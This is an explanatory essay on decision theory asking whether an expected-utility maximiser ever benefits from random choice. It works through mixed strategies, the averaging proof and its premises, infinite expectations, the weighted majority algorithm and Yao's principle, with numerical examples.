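# Does an expected-utility maximiser ever benefit from true randomness?

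## Expected utility, random choice and what counts as random

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when the results are uncertain. The agent scores each possible result by how good it is, weights the scores by probabilities, and picks the option with the highest average. An agent that does this with one probability distribution is an expected-utility maximiser. Since the 1920s, philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have argued over whether such an agent ever gains by letting a random device decide, such as a coin, a die, a computer's random number generator or an instrument that detects single photons.

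Random choice is common. Medical researchers assign patients to treatments by lot, and game theorists recommend that players randomise their moves. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, adds the example of AlphaZero, a Go program that explores moves partly at random. The textbook answer, which has a short proof, is nevertheless that an expected-utility maximiser never needs to choose at random. How widely the proof applies depends on what its terms mean, and "random" is the hardest of them to define.

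### Acts, states and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility theory with a person deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. Her two possible acts are taking it and leaving it. The states are the things outside her control that affect the result, here rain or no rain. An act and a state together determine an outcome, and the outcome's utility is a number for how much she prefers it. Suppose the probability of rain is 0.6, and her utilities are 5 for being dry but encumbered, 0 for being wet, and 10 for being dry with her hands free.

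Write U(a,s) for the utility of act a when the state is s, and p(s) for the probability she gives to s. The expected utility of a is then

EU(a) = Σₛ p(s) U(a,s)

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it.

The choice depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, not just on the order of the outcomes. If the utilities were 4, 2 and 8, the three outcomes would stay in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, does not change how the options rank.

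"State" covers everything relevant that the agent's choice does not settle, including any other person's move. The formula uses the same p(s) for every act, which is justified only if the choice has no bearing on the state. Icard points out that it can have a bearing in two ways. The choice might cause the state, as when an opponent learns the agent's strategy and then responds. Or it might only be evidence about the state, as when a shrewd opponent has already guessed which way the agent leans. Rival versions of the theory differ in how they treat such evidence.

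A fixed choice, which game theorists call a pure strategy, uses no random device. It can also be a rule that assigns an act to each observation. If the walker can check a barometer first, "take the umbrella when the needle is low, otherwise leave it" is a fixed choice. With two acts and two possible readings, there are four such rules, and she can calculate the expected utility of each.

### Mixtures

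A mixture (in game theory, a mixed strategy) is a probability distribution over fixed choices, which the agent carries out with a random device. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, gives a traveller a drawer full of coins with various known biases. She has to choose between a fast itinerary with a risky connection and a slow one with time to spare. To adopt a mixture she takes a coin from the drawer, tosses it, and books one itinerary on heads and the other on tails. If δ(a) is the probability that the coin selects act a, the mixture has expected utility

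EU(δ) = Σₛ p(s) Σₐ δ(a) U(a,s)

For the walker with the umbrella, a fair coin gives 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.5.

The formula multiplies p(s) by δ(a), which is valid only when the device is independent of the state. Zollman insists on this condition because otherwise the traveller would want a "coin" that books the fast itinerary exactly when her first flight is on time. In the umbrella example, an independent coin that selects the umbrella 60% of the time scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6. A device that also selects the umbrella 60% of the time, but always on the rainy days, scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. The extra 2.4 comes entirely from information about the weather, so the second device is a forecast, and following it is a fixed choice.

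Icard adds the condition that an act must be worth the same whether the agent chooses it directly or by tossing a coin. Someone who enjoys gambling, or who is relieved to be able to blame the coin, faces a different decision problem, because for that person tossing the coin is an act with outcomes of its own.

Neither condition involves physics. Zollman says that the metaphysics of chance is unimportant here, and that the traveller could just as well ask a friend to choose for her. On his account, a mixture is a choice to be less certain of one's own act than one could be. Ordinary indecision does not count as a mixture. In his example, Julie cannot say today what she will order for lunch tomorrow because she has not deliberated yet.

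### A coin under a cup

In everyday use, probability can express uncertainty, meaning that the agent does not know a fact that is already settled, or chance, meaning that nothing beforehand settles what will happen. The statistician David Spiegelhalter, in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* (2024), illustrates the difference with a coin toss. He asks an audience for the probability of heads before the toss, and people happily answer 50–50. He then tosses the coin, looks at it without showing them, and asks again. The result is now settled and only the audience's ignorance remains, but most people hesitate and then grudgingly give the same answer.

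A bet on the coin has utility 1 for a correct call and 0 for a wrong one. Before the toss, calling heads has expected utility 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The calculation is the same if the coin has already landed and is hidden under a cup, because the formula's only inputs are p and U, and neither indicates whether the state is settled. Wagenmakers (2025), in *Why Bayesians Need Not be Puzzled by Probability Puzzles*, traces this point to Augustus De Morgan, who in 1838 imagined drawing a ball from an urn and holding it in his hand without looking. De Morgan wrote that his position with respect to knowledge of the ball had not changed in any way.

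The calculation is the same even if the 0.5 before the toss is a real feature of the world and the 0.5 afterwards is not. This follows from a rule that the philosopher David Lewis named the Principal Principle. Roughly, an agent who knows that the chance of an outcome is x, and has no inside information about how it turned out, should believe in that outcome to degree x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* lists this deference to chance among the widely discussed constraints on what chance must be. A known chance therefore enters the sum as an ordinary p(s), just as a probability that reflects only ignorance does.

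The covered coin does differ from the untossed one in what people can find out, since the agent can lift the cup and someone else may already have looked. Wagenmakers describes a gambler who rolls two dice with his eyes closed while the dealer watches. The gambler's probability of two ones is still 1/36, while the dealer's is practically 0 or 1. The dealer then says that one of the dice shows a one, and the gambler's probability rises although the dice have not moved. It rises to 1/11 if the dealer would have said so whenever at least one die showed a one, and to 1/6 if the dealer was reporting on whichever die landed nearer the gambler.

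Whether anything in nature happens by chance is a further question, and quantum measurements are the best candidates. Landsman (2019) explains in *Randomness?* that a deterministic theory that reproduces the quantum predictions must either allow influences faster than light or give up the assumption that experimenters' settings are independent of the system they measure. Tossed coins are much weaker candidates. In *Probability is in the Mind*, from Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a robot with sharp eyes and a good grasp of physics that watches a coin-flipping machine and predicts the result with 90% accuracy.

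### Five properties of a random source

Landsman argues that "random" has no single meaning, and that people always define it by its opposite. In Aristotle's example, a man who goes to market for food meets his debtor there by chance, because he did not go for that purpose. John Arbuthnot wrote in 1692 that the fall of a die is chance only because nobody knows the force and direction of the throw. Biologists call mutations random because they occur independently of whether they help or harm the organism, whatever the physics behind them.

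Icard applies much the same thought to decisions. A good random device has several "dissociable properties", and an argument for randomising may rest on only some of them. Five are worth keeping apart:

1. The agent does not know the result in advance.
2. The result is independent of the state.
3. Other parties cannot predict the result.
4. The result differs between occasions, or between copies of the agent, that are otherwise identical.
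5. The result is objectively chancy.

An agent may know an outcome that others don't, or others may know one that the agent doesn't. Eagle (2005), in *Randomness is Unpredictability*, recalls the statistician Ronald Fisher's test of a woman who claimed to taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. She gets eight cups, four of each kind, in an order that must be random to her but known to the experimenters so that they can score her answers. In the reverse case, an opponent sees the agent's coin before moving, while the agent doesn't know how it landed. If the opponent wins by matching the coin, the agent's probability of winning drops from 1/2 to zero. The coin is also no longer independent of the state, because the state includes the opponent's move, which now depends on the coin.

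A sample can be independent of the quantity being studied without being chosen by chance. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on chance, a researcher who wants a representative sample of incomes could take everyone whose minute of birth ends in 7. Anyone with the birth records could list that sample beforehand, but it works well as long as minute of birth is unrelated to income.

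Difference between copies is another separate property. *True randomness from realistic quantum devices* (Frauchiger, Renner and Troyer, 2013) describes two generators that replay the same stored string of bits. Each is likely to pass any statistical test of uniformity, yet whoever holds one can predict the other, and two agents who relied on them would always choose alike. Serial numbers, by contrast, reliably differ between machines but involve no uncertainty. Across occasions, the relevant property is a fresh draw, meaning a new random number each time the decision comes up. A coin tossed once and left under a cup does not provide this, because it shows the same face however often the agent looks.

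Chance does not guarantee the other properties. A quantum device set to produce heads 99 times in 100 is chancy but very easy to predict. The output of a fair device stops being secret as soon as somebody reads the display.

Physicists and cryptographers tend to require several of these properties at once. Frauchiger and colleagues call a process "truly random" only if every outcome is equally likely and the result is uncorrelated with anything anyone could have known beforehand. Acín and Masanes, in *Certified randomness in quantum physics* (2017), ask for bits that are unpredictable "not only to the user of the device, but to any observer". A pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long random-looking sequence, meets neither definition, because the seed determines every later digit. These strict requirements are sensible for running a lottery or making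 encryption keys, but a decision problem may require far less.

The list leaves out a disorderly appearance because it is a poor guide to who can predict a sequence. Writing the binary numbers one after another (0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on) gives the Champernowne sequence, in which every block of digits turns up as often as it would in fair coin tosses, yet anyone who knows the rule can work out the digit at any position. Frauchiger and colleagues make the same point with lottery numbers, since nobody would reuse last week's even though they are probably as patternless as next week's.

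The digits of pi are random in some senses but not others. Suppose an agent bases a decision on whether the thousandth decimal digit is even. The agent does not know the digit until it computes it, and the digit is unrelated to things like the weather. But anyone who knows the rule can compute the same digit, a copy of the agent will get the same result, and no chance is involved. Even the agent's ignorance depends on its limited reasoning, since a perfect reasoner, whose probabilities respect every mathematical truth, would already give the correct digit probability 1.

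| Source | Unknown to the agent | Independent of the state | Unpredictable to others | Differs between occasions or copies | Chancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The thousandth decimal of pi | Until the agent computes it | Yes, for the weather | No, if they know the rule | No | No |
| Whether a clock's second hand is on an even number | Yes, if the agent has not been watching | Yes, unless the state keeps time with the clock | Only if they cannot tell when the agent will look | Between occasions, but not between copies that look together | No |
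| A coin that an opponent sees before moving | Yes | No, if the opponent acts on it | No | Yes, with a new toss each time | Doubtful |
| A fair quantum measurement, kept secret | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a new measurement each time | Yes, on the usual reading of the physics |

Only the quantum device has a yes in every column. Wherever a random choice seems to help, we should ask which column's property produces the gain, and whether a clock or a page of digits would have worked as well.

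## Why a fixed choice is enough: the proof and its premises

Zollman's traveller, who has the drawer full of coins, is choosing between a fast flight and a slow one. He puts the probability that her first leg is late at 0.2. The fast flight is worth 1 to her if she makes the connection and 0 if she misses it. He leaves the value of the slow flight open, but he does say that she will check afterwards how the fast one fared, and will reproach herself if it was on time. Suppose, then, that the slow flight is worth 0.2 if the fast one would have worked out and 0.7 if it would not. Her expected utilities are

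Fast flight: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

Slow flight: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.3

If she flips a fair coin to choose her flight, her expected utility is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. If the coin picks the fast flight with probability p, her expected utility is 0.3 + 0.5p. This increases with p, so she does best when p = 1, which is the same as choosing the fast flight without a coin.

### The proof

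The general proof only changes the order of a sum. Take the formula for the expected utility of a mixture δ and collect the terms for each act:

EU(δ) = Σₛ p(s) Σₐ δ(a) U(a,s) = Σₐ δ(a) Σₛ p(s) U(a,s) = Σₐ δ(a) EU(a)

The probabilities δ(a) add up to 1, so the expected utility of the mixture is a weighted average of the expected utilities of its ingredients. An average can't be higher than every number that goes into it. So some ingredient is at least as good as the mixture, and the agent can choose it instead. If the ingredients differ in expected utility, the best of them is strictly better than the mixture.

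Icard points out that the argument still works if a mixture can be worth less than the weighted average of its ingredients, as long as it is never worth more. A value function with this property is called convex. Anyone who wants to show that randomising strictly helps has to start from a value function that is not convex.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a rule that doesn't average utilities in the ordinary way. Her agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by some function r of its probability instead of the probability itself. In Zollman's example, one gamble loses 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise wins 2. A second gamble wins 10 in the cases where the first loses, and otherwise loses 2. Their expected utilities are 0.8 and −0.8, so an expected-utility maximiser takes the first. If r(p) is the square root of p, Buchak's agent values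 the gambles at about 1.38 and 1.79, and values a random mixture that picks the first 51.7% of the time at about 2.42. The agent therefore prefers randomising to either gamble, but only because it has given up ordinary averaging.

### Plans that depend on observations

The agent often sees evidence before acting. The lecture notes *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* give an example with two urns. Urn 1 holds 10 red balls, 20 blue and 70 green, and urn 2 holds 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. The agent sees the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns and has to name the urn. Naming urn 2 when the ball came from urn 1 gives a loss of 10, and the opposite mistake gives a loss of 6. A fixed rule assigns one of the two urns to each of the three colours, so there are eight fixed rules.

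If each urn has probability 1/2, the best rule is to name urn 1 for a green ball and urn 2 for a red or blue one. It loses 3 on average when the ball comes from urn 1 and 1.2 when it comes from urn 2, so its expected loss is 2.1. Suppose another agent does the same for red and green but tosses a biased coin when the ball is blue, naming urn 1 with probability 9/22. This agent could just as well toss the coin before the draw and write down the answer for blue, so the randomised rule is a mixture of two fixed rules. With probability 13/22 the agent follows the rule that loses 2.1, and with probability 9/22 a rule that names urn 1 for both blue and green, which loses 2.3. The mixture's expected loss is about 2.18, slightly worse than the 2.1 from the best fixed rule.

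Every randomised plan can be written in this way as a weighted mix of fixed rules. The weight on each fixed rule is the product of the probabilities that the randomised plan gives to that rule's answers. For plans with several steps, this result is Kuhn's theorem, which requires that the agent remember what it has already seen and done. Another set of lecture notes, *Bayes decision theory* (2003), covers infinitely many observations and acts. Its proof treats the output of the random device as a number ω, and each value of ω gives a fixed rule. The expected loss of the randomised rule is the average of the expected losses of these fixed rules, so if the randomised rule is optimal, almost every value of ω must give an optimal fixed rule.

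Much of this framework comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. His *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) defines a decision function as a rule that determines what to observe next, when to stop and what to conclude. The randomised version uses a "chance mechanism" at each of these steps. Wald calculated a rule's risk separately for each possible state of affairs, without starting from a single prior (the agent's distribution over states before seeing any data). A rule's risk is its expected loss plus the expected cost of the observations. One rule is uniformly better than another if its risk is never higher and is lower in at least one state.

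Rules can be compared this way without a prior, but that doesn't give an expected-utility maximiser a reason to randomise. *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* shows that when the number of states is finite, any rule that no other rule uniformly beats is optimal for some prior. For the rule with the 9/22 coin, that prior gives urn 1 a probability of 6/11. With that prior, an agent who sees a blue ball is indifferent between the urns, so two of the fixed rules do equally well. The coin makes the expected loss 24/11 whichever urn the ball came from, and no rule has a lower worst case, which may matter to a statistician who refuses to state a prior.

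Even that statistician may not need a coin. Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Elimination of Randomization in Certain Statistical Decision Procedures and Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, proved that every randomised rule has an equivalent fixed rule if the data vary continuously and there are finitely many possible distributions and decisions. Suppose the balls also varied continuously in weight, in the same way in both urns and for every colour. The statistician could then name urn 1 for the lightest 9/22 of blue balls and urn 2 for the rest, with the same risks as when using the coin. This works because weight is unrelated to the urn, whether or not the weights came about by chance. The result can fail when there are infinitely many possible distributions, and Dvoretzky and colleagues gave counterexamples.

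### What the proof assumes

The proof is simple arithmetic, so any real gain from randomising has to come from a false premise. There are six:

1. The agent has one probability distribution over states, and one utility function.
2. The states have the same probabilities whichever mixture the agent chooses.
3. The agent may choose any ingredient of the mixture outright.
4. The agent can carry out any fixed plan.
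5. The act of randomising brings no reward or penalty of its own.
6. The expected utilities are finite.

Suppose the traveller hears that bad weather is coming and can say only that the probability of a delay is between 0.2 and 0.7. One proposal for such cases is to rank each option by its lowest expected utility over that range. The lowest value is 0.3 for both flights, but the fast flight has it when the probability of delay is 0.7, and the slow flight when it is 0.2. Because the flights do worst at opposite ends of the range, choosing between them with a fair coin raises the lowest value to 0.425.

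Zollman describes a similar case with utilities. Another traveller knows the probabilities but can't decide how to weigh his career against time with his family. If only family counts, the fast flight scores 1 and the slow one 0. If only career counts, the scores are reversed. Either flight could therefore score as low as 0, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives an expected score of 0.5 however he weighs the two.

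The requirement that states keep their probabilities fails when an opponent learns the agent's mixture before moving, because p(s) then depends on the mixture. Icard uses rock-paper-scissors as an example. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, an agent who settles on rock will face paper and get −1, while one who gives each move a probability of 1/3 has an expected utility of 0.

But a choice can affect the state without making a coin useful. In another of Zollman's examples, a cook wonders whether a soufflé has fallen, and opening the oven may make it fall. Opening the door is equally risky whether the cook decides by deliberating or by tossing a coin, so the value of tossing is still the average of the values of opening the door and leaving it shut. A coin can help only if the state responds to how the agent chooses, and not just to which act the agent chooses.

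One dissenting view about medical trials is best understood as a challenge to the second premise. *Randomization in Experimental Design* claims that the Bayesian case against assigning patients at random rests on a faulty analysis that goes back at least to Wald, and that randomising can raise expected utility. It argues that a lottery stops underlying differences between patients from influencing which allocation the experimenter carries out. If it does, the same allocation has different prospects depending on whether an experimenter or a lottery picks it. The second premise would then be false, but the arithmetic would still hold.

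The third premise fails if the traveller's employer forbids her to book the fast flight with a probability above 1/2. Her best permitted option is then the fair coin, worth 0.55, because she can't choose the fast flight outright and the slow one is worth only 0.3. Quantilizers, which sample from a trusted distribution instead of taking the top-scoring action, work under limits of this kind.

Icard illustrates why the agent must be able to carry out fixed plans with the example of a driver who will come to 35 stop signs on empty roads. At each sign there is a 1 in 10 chance that a patrol officer is watching, and a ticket costs 20, so skipping a sign costs 2 on average. Stopping K times costs 1.1 to the power K, because the wear on the car builds up. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and skip 3, for a total expected cost of about 27.1, but a driver with no memory of her earlier stops can't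 follow it. Always stopping costs about 28.1, and never stopping costs around 70. If she skips each sign at random with probability 0.1, the expected cost falls to about 27.4, which closes most of the gap between always stopping and the best plan.

### When observers reward the coin

Zollman imagines a host who offers a guest two cookies, one much larger than the other. The host will think the guest greedy if he takes the large one and absurdly modest if he takes the small one, but approves of people who toss a coin first. The guest therefore does better by tossing a coin than by choosing a cookie directly.

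Zollman cites an experiment by Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez, who found that people were more forgiving of apparently unfair behaviour when it resulted from a coin flip, even if the person who benefited could have chosen to be fair without one. Icard, however, mentions evidence that people are reluctant to leave morally charged decisions to a chance device.

The theorem still holds if we list tossing the coin in front of the host as a separate act, which brings a cookie plus the host's good opinion. Tossing the coin is then a fixed choice, and the guest gains nothing by choosing at random whether to do it. Zollman likewise counts eight outcomes instead of four for a traveller who enjoys tossing coins, because she can reach each of the original four with or without a coin. The drawback, in his view, is that the coin no longer mixes the original outcomes.

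The guest only needs the host to believe that the coin decided, so none of the five properties of a random source is essential to his gain. If the host couldn't see how the coin landed, the guest would do even better by taking the large cookie whatever the result. Zollman makes the same point about a scientist, Ann, who assigns patients by lot only because her colleague Bob distrusts any other method. She would prefer to use the assignment she thinks best if she could persuade Bob that it was random, though Zollman adds that doing so may be unethical.

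### Infinite expectations

Let an agent name any whole number n, starting from 1, and receive a utility of 2ⁿ. Every fixed choice is worth a finite amount, and none of them is best, because naming n + 1 pays twice as much as naming n. Now suppose the agent tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads, and names the number of tosses. The probability of naming n is 2⁻ⁿ, so the expected utility is

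½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum grows without limit. The mixture has infinite expected utility, which puts it above every fixed number the agent could name.

A mixture can beat every fixed choice only if its expected utility is infinite, so the lack of a best number isn't enough by itself. In an example from *Bayes decision theory*, the agent names a whole number m and loses 1/m. Again there is no best choice, since a larger m always loses less. But any mixture has some positive expected loss, and the agent can beat it by naming a large enough number. Whenever a mixture's expected utility is finite, at least one of its ingredients does at least as well as the mixture. If every ingredient fell short, the average shortfall would be greater than zero, but the proof requires it to be exactly zero.

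The payoffs and probabilities here are those of the St Petersburg game, which Daniel Bernoulli discussed in 1738. Many people think the game shows that something is wrong with expected utility theory. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) calls it implausible that an agent should pay any finite price for a ticket. It defends a different rule, which requires an agent to choose one option over another only if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of payoff, and a better chance of reaching some. Under that rule, an agent may take either the ticket or a sure 100.

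The standard theory also gives the agent little guidance on how to randomise. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) points out that the theory assigns the same infinite value to the St Petersburg gamble and to a one-half chance of getting it. So an agent in the naming game could toss a coin to decide between playing the gamble and naming 1, and the theory would count this as just as good as playing the gamble outright. The paper also considers hyperreal numbers, which include infinite quantities of different sizes and make the half chance worth half as much. The gamble's value is still infinite, so it beats every option with a finite value.

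An agent whose utilities have an upper limit never faces this problem. Neither does an agent whose only random source is a pseudorandom generator with a fixed-length seed. Such a generator has finitely many possible outputs, so the numbers it could lead the agent to name have a maximum, and the expected utility is finite. The gain requires a source whose values have no upper limit, but the source doesn't have to be truly random. If the agent could observe a quantity whose value was already fixed, and beforehand gave each value n a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, the fixed rule "name whatever you observe" would have the same infinite expectation.

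### Ties

When all six premises hold, an expected-utility maximiser may toss a coin only if the options are tied. If the probability of a delay were 8/15, the traveller's two flights would each be worth 7/15, and so would tossing any coin in her drawer to choose between them. She could toss one but would gain nothing by it, and any effort in fetching the coin would be a reason not to. *Bayes decision theory* says of tied options that "we may as well just take one of them."

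Philosophers disagree about how common ties are. Zollman quotes Montaigne, who thought there is always some difference between any two things, however slight, that draws us towards one of them. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser thought ties do occur, but denied that a coin resolves them. Opening the drawer adds a mixture for every possible bias to the traveller's two equally good options. All her options are still equally good, and she still has to pick one. Taking whichever flight is listed first would do just as well. The theory therefore doesn't explain why people go out of their way to find a coin, or why they want a fair one.

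One explanation comes from a verse by the Danish poet Piet Hein, which Zollman also quotes. While the penny is in the air, you realise which result you are hoping for. You have learned something about your preferences, and you can then ignore how the coin lands. An expected-utility maximiser has no use for this, because the theory assumes that the maximiser already knows its utilities.

### Regret after the draw

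Zollman connects the case against mixtures with the standard value-of-information result that, under suitable conditions, an expected-utility maximiser would never pay to avoid free information. Similarly, it would never pay to be less certain of its own act. It loses nothing by tossing a coin to settle a tie, because the tied options are equally good.

An agent who strictly prefers a mixture is in a stranger position, because either result will disappoint her. Suppose a traveller knows only that the probability of a delay is between 0.2 and 0.7, and ranks options by their lowest expected utility. She asks a friend to toss a fair coin and book accordingly, which she values at 0.425. The friend tells her the coin landed heads, so she has a ticket for the fast flight, which she values at 0.3. Tails would have been just as disappointing. She knew this before the toss, so she would have paid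 her friend not to tell her the result. Now that she has heard it, she would like to toss again.

If the range were 0.3 to 0.7, the slow flight's lowest value would be 0.35, while the fast flight's would still be 0.3. On hearing "heads", she would wish she had booked the slow flight, although she had earlier rejected that option in favour of the coin.

Someone who prefers a mixture to its ingredients feels regret only when learning the result removes whatever made the mixture attractive. Zollman concludes that nobody with such a preference can avoid this problem, but his example of the guest with the two cookies suggests otherwise. The guest is happy to learn which cookie he gets, because the toss has already won him the host's approval and the result doesn't take it away.

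It can be hard to say whether tossing a coin makes a choice fair. Zollman describes a father who can attend either his daughter's softball game or his son's concert, and who tosses a coin to be fair. The child who loses can then ask for another toss on the same grounds as the first. The father can refuse if fairness means giving the children equal chances, since he has already done that, but if it means treating them equally in the end, the toss didn't achieve that.

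In the naming game, an agent that lets coin tosses choose its number is certain to regret the result. Suppose the coin first lands heads on the third toss, so the agent names 3 and receives 8. Before that toss, it valued its prospect above any finite amount, and it could have received 16 by naming 4.

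## Judging by the worst case: algorithms, experiments and unknown probabilities

Someone hides a prize worth 1 in one of two boxes and lets an agent open one of them. An agent that gives each box a probability of 1/2 expects 0.5 whether it picks a box outright or tosses a coin to choose. Another agent refuses to put a probability on where the prize is, and scores each option by its worst case. Picking either box outright scores 0, because the prize may be in the other one. Tossing a coin scores 0.5, because the agent then has a 1/2 chance of finding the prize wherever it is hidden.

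In the notation used earlier, the worst-case score of a mixture δ satisfies

minₛ Σₐ δ(a) U(a,s) ≥ Σₐ δ(a) minₛ U(a,s)

The left side averages over the acts and then finds the worst state for that average, while the right side finds the worst state for each act separately. Often no single state is the worst for every act, and then the left side is larger. An agent with one probability distribution takes averages at both steps, so the order makes no difference and a mixture gains nothing.

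As before, the coin must be independent of the state. If the person with the prize sees the coin land before choosing a box, the agent gets the value on the right side, which is 0.

### The weighted majority algorithm

Theoretical computer scientists usually judge an algorithm by its worst case, and by that standard random choices often help. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, argued that people should be suspicious of such results. He quoted the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who thought that for every randomised method there is a non-randomised one that performs better "but requires more thought". Yudkowsky tested this claim on an algorithm for which there seems to be a proof of the opposite.

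The algorithm combines the yes-or-no predictions of n experts, who might be judging whether each photograph of a forest shows a camouflaged tank. Every expert starts with a weight of 1. In each round the algorithm adds up the weights for "yes" and for "no", predicts the answer with the larger total, and halves the weight of every expert who was wrong. Let m be the number of mistakes the best expert makes over the whole sequence, and M the number the algorithm makes.

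Whenever the algorithm errs, at least half the total weight was behind the wrong answer. Halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total, so after M mistakes the total is at most n(3/4)ᴹ. The best expert alone still has a weight of (1/2)ᵐ, and the total can't be less than that. Comparing the two gives

M ≤ 2.41(m + log₂ n)

The randomised version updates the weights in the same way, but predicts "yes" with a probability equal to the share of the weight behind "yes". If a share F of the weight is behind the wrong answer, the algorithm errs with probability F, and the total weight shrinks by a factor of 1 − F/2. A similar calculation limits the expected number of mistakes:

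M ≤ 1.39m + 2 ln n

With 16 experts, the best of whom makes 10 mistakes, the first limit is about 33.7 and the second about 19.4.

The randomised version does better in rounds where slightly more than half the weight is behind the wrong answer. The deterministic version is certain to err in such a round, while the randomised version errs only about half the time. The first limit allows for a sequence made up of the most damaging rounds possible, as if an adversary who could read the weights had picked every photograph. The randomised version doesn't learn any faster, because the algorithm sees the right answer after each round whatever it predicted.

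Yudkowsky suggests checking this by recording bits from a quantum device and copying them. The randomised algorithm uses one copy, and the adversary gets the other before picking the photographs. The bits come from the same random process as before, but the second limit no longer holds. The improvement therefore depends on the photographs being independent of the bits, not on physical chance.

He predicts that the deterministic version will make fewer mistakes on real problems, where nobody picks the examples maliciously. If 70% of the cards in a shuffled pack are blue, someone who always bets on blue is right 70% of the time, while someone who bets on blue at random 70% of the time is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. One reader of the post simulated experts who erred independently of one another, and the randomised version did worse on average, though both versions did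 far better than their worst-case limits.

Yudkowsky also objects that a smaller upper limit on mistakes doesn't prove that an algorithm is better, since someone may later prove a tighter limit for its rival. But no proof could close the gap completely here. Suppose there are two experts, one who always says "yes" and one who always says "no", and an adversary who makes every prediction of the algorithm wrong. Any deterministic algorithm then errs in every round, while the better expert errs in at most half of them, so M is at least 2m. The upper limit for the randomised version is 1.39m + 1.39, which is below 2m once m reaches 3.

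### Reading bits at random

In the comments on *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson agreed that randomness never helps on average for a fixed probability distribution over inputs. He then gave an example where it helps in the worst case. Either n/3 or 2n/3 of the bits in an n-bit string are ones, and the task is to find out which by reading as few bits as possible.

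Suppose n is 300. A deterministic algorithm might read 200 bits and find 100 zeros and 100 ones. If the remaining bits are all zeros, the string has 100 ones, and if they are all ones, it has 200. The algorithm needs one more bit to be certain, so its worst case is 201 reads, or 2n/3 + 1 in general. An algorithm that reads 51 randomly chosen bits and answers with the majority is right more than 99% of the time, whether the string has 300 bits or 300 million.

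Another commenter, Don Geddis, complained that Aaronson was comparing certainty with high probability. Aaronson replied with a second task. Exactly n/4 of the bits are ones, all in the same half of the string, and the algorithm must determine which half. A deterministic algorithm may see only zeros in its first n/4 reads, so it needs n/4 + 1 reads to be sure of the answer. If the algorithm picks positions at random, each read has a 1/4 chance of finding a one, and the first one it finds reveals the answer. It therefore needs about 4 reads on average for any string, and its answer is always correct.

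An agent with a uniform prior considers every arrangement of the bits equally likely, so it gains nothing from choosing positions at random in either task. For the first task, it can read the first 51 bits. Its probability of error is the same as if it had drawn 51 different positions at random, because shuffling the bits has the same effect on the sample as shuffling the positions.

For the second task, a fixed order can improve on Aaronson's 4 reads. The agent reads one bit at a time, alternating between the halves and starting with the left. About half the bits are ones in the half that has any, so the agent needs about two reads there, on average, to find one. The total is about 3 reads if the ones are on the left and 4 if they are on the right, for an average of 3.5. This is the kind of improvement Jaynes had in mind, a better method found with a little more thought.

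An algorithm that picks positions at random doesn't need the uniform prior, because every string then behaves like a shuffled one, even if all its ones are in a block at the end. Aaronson explained that he looks at the worst case because he doesn't presume to know which inputs a program will receive, not because he thinks the environment is hostile. Yudkowsky agreed that finding the right distribution can be hard work, but thought it better to use what one believes about the environment than to prepare for an adversary who isn't there. He expected any environment too orderly to treat as random to have enough structure to be worth exploiting.

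Other commenters pointed out that worst-case inputs can occur without an adversary. Quicksort, a common sorting method, can be very slow on lists that are already in order, and computer programs often produce such lists. More generally, a short program has a worst input with a short description: "the input on which this program does worst". A prior that favours simple inputs will give that input a noticeable probability. Randomly shuffling the list first protects against this. That doesn't contradict the proof, because some fixed shuffle would do at least as well as a random one. But a fixed shuffle with a short description has the same weakness, and the easiest way to get one without a short description is to draw it at random. A single draw, made in advance and used for every list, would be enough.

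### Yao's principle

Andrew Yao proved in 1977 that the worst-case and average approaches lead to the same number. Lance Fortnow (2006), in *Favorite Theorems*, presents the result as a game. Alice chooses a deterministic algorithm, Ian chooses an input, and Alice pays Ian the cost of running her algorithm on his input. Each may choose at random. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that there is a cost t such that Alice has a randomised algorithm with an expected cost of at most t on every input, and Ian has a distribution over inputs on which every algorithm has an expected cost of at least t. In symbols,

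min over R of max over x of E[cost(R, x)] = max over μ of min over A of E[cost(A, x)]

Here R is a randomised algorithm and A is a deterministic one. On the left, x is a particular input, and on the right, x is drawn from the distribution μ.

In Aaronson's second task, t is about 3.5 for long strings. If Ian makes every arrangement equally likely, no order of reading beats alternating between the halves, which averages 3.5 reads. If Alice tosses a coin to choose the starting half, then alternates between the halves and reads a random position each time, she also averages 3.5 reads, whatever string Ian has chosen.

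An expected-utility maximiser with Ian's distribution as its prior would therefore expect 3.5 reads and wouldn't need a coin. But a particular string can take more. If the ones come at the end of their half, reading each half from left to right takes n/2 + 1 reads.

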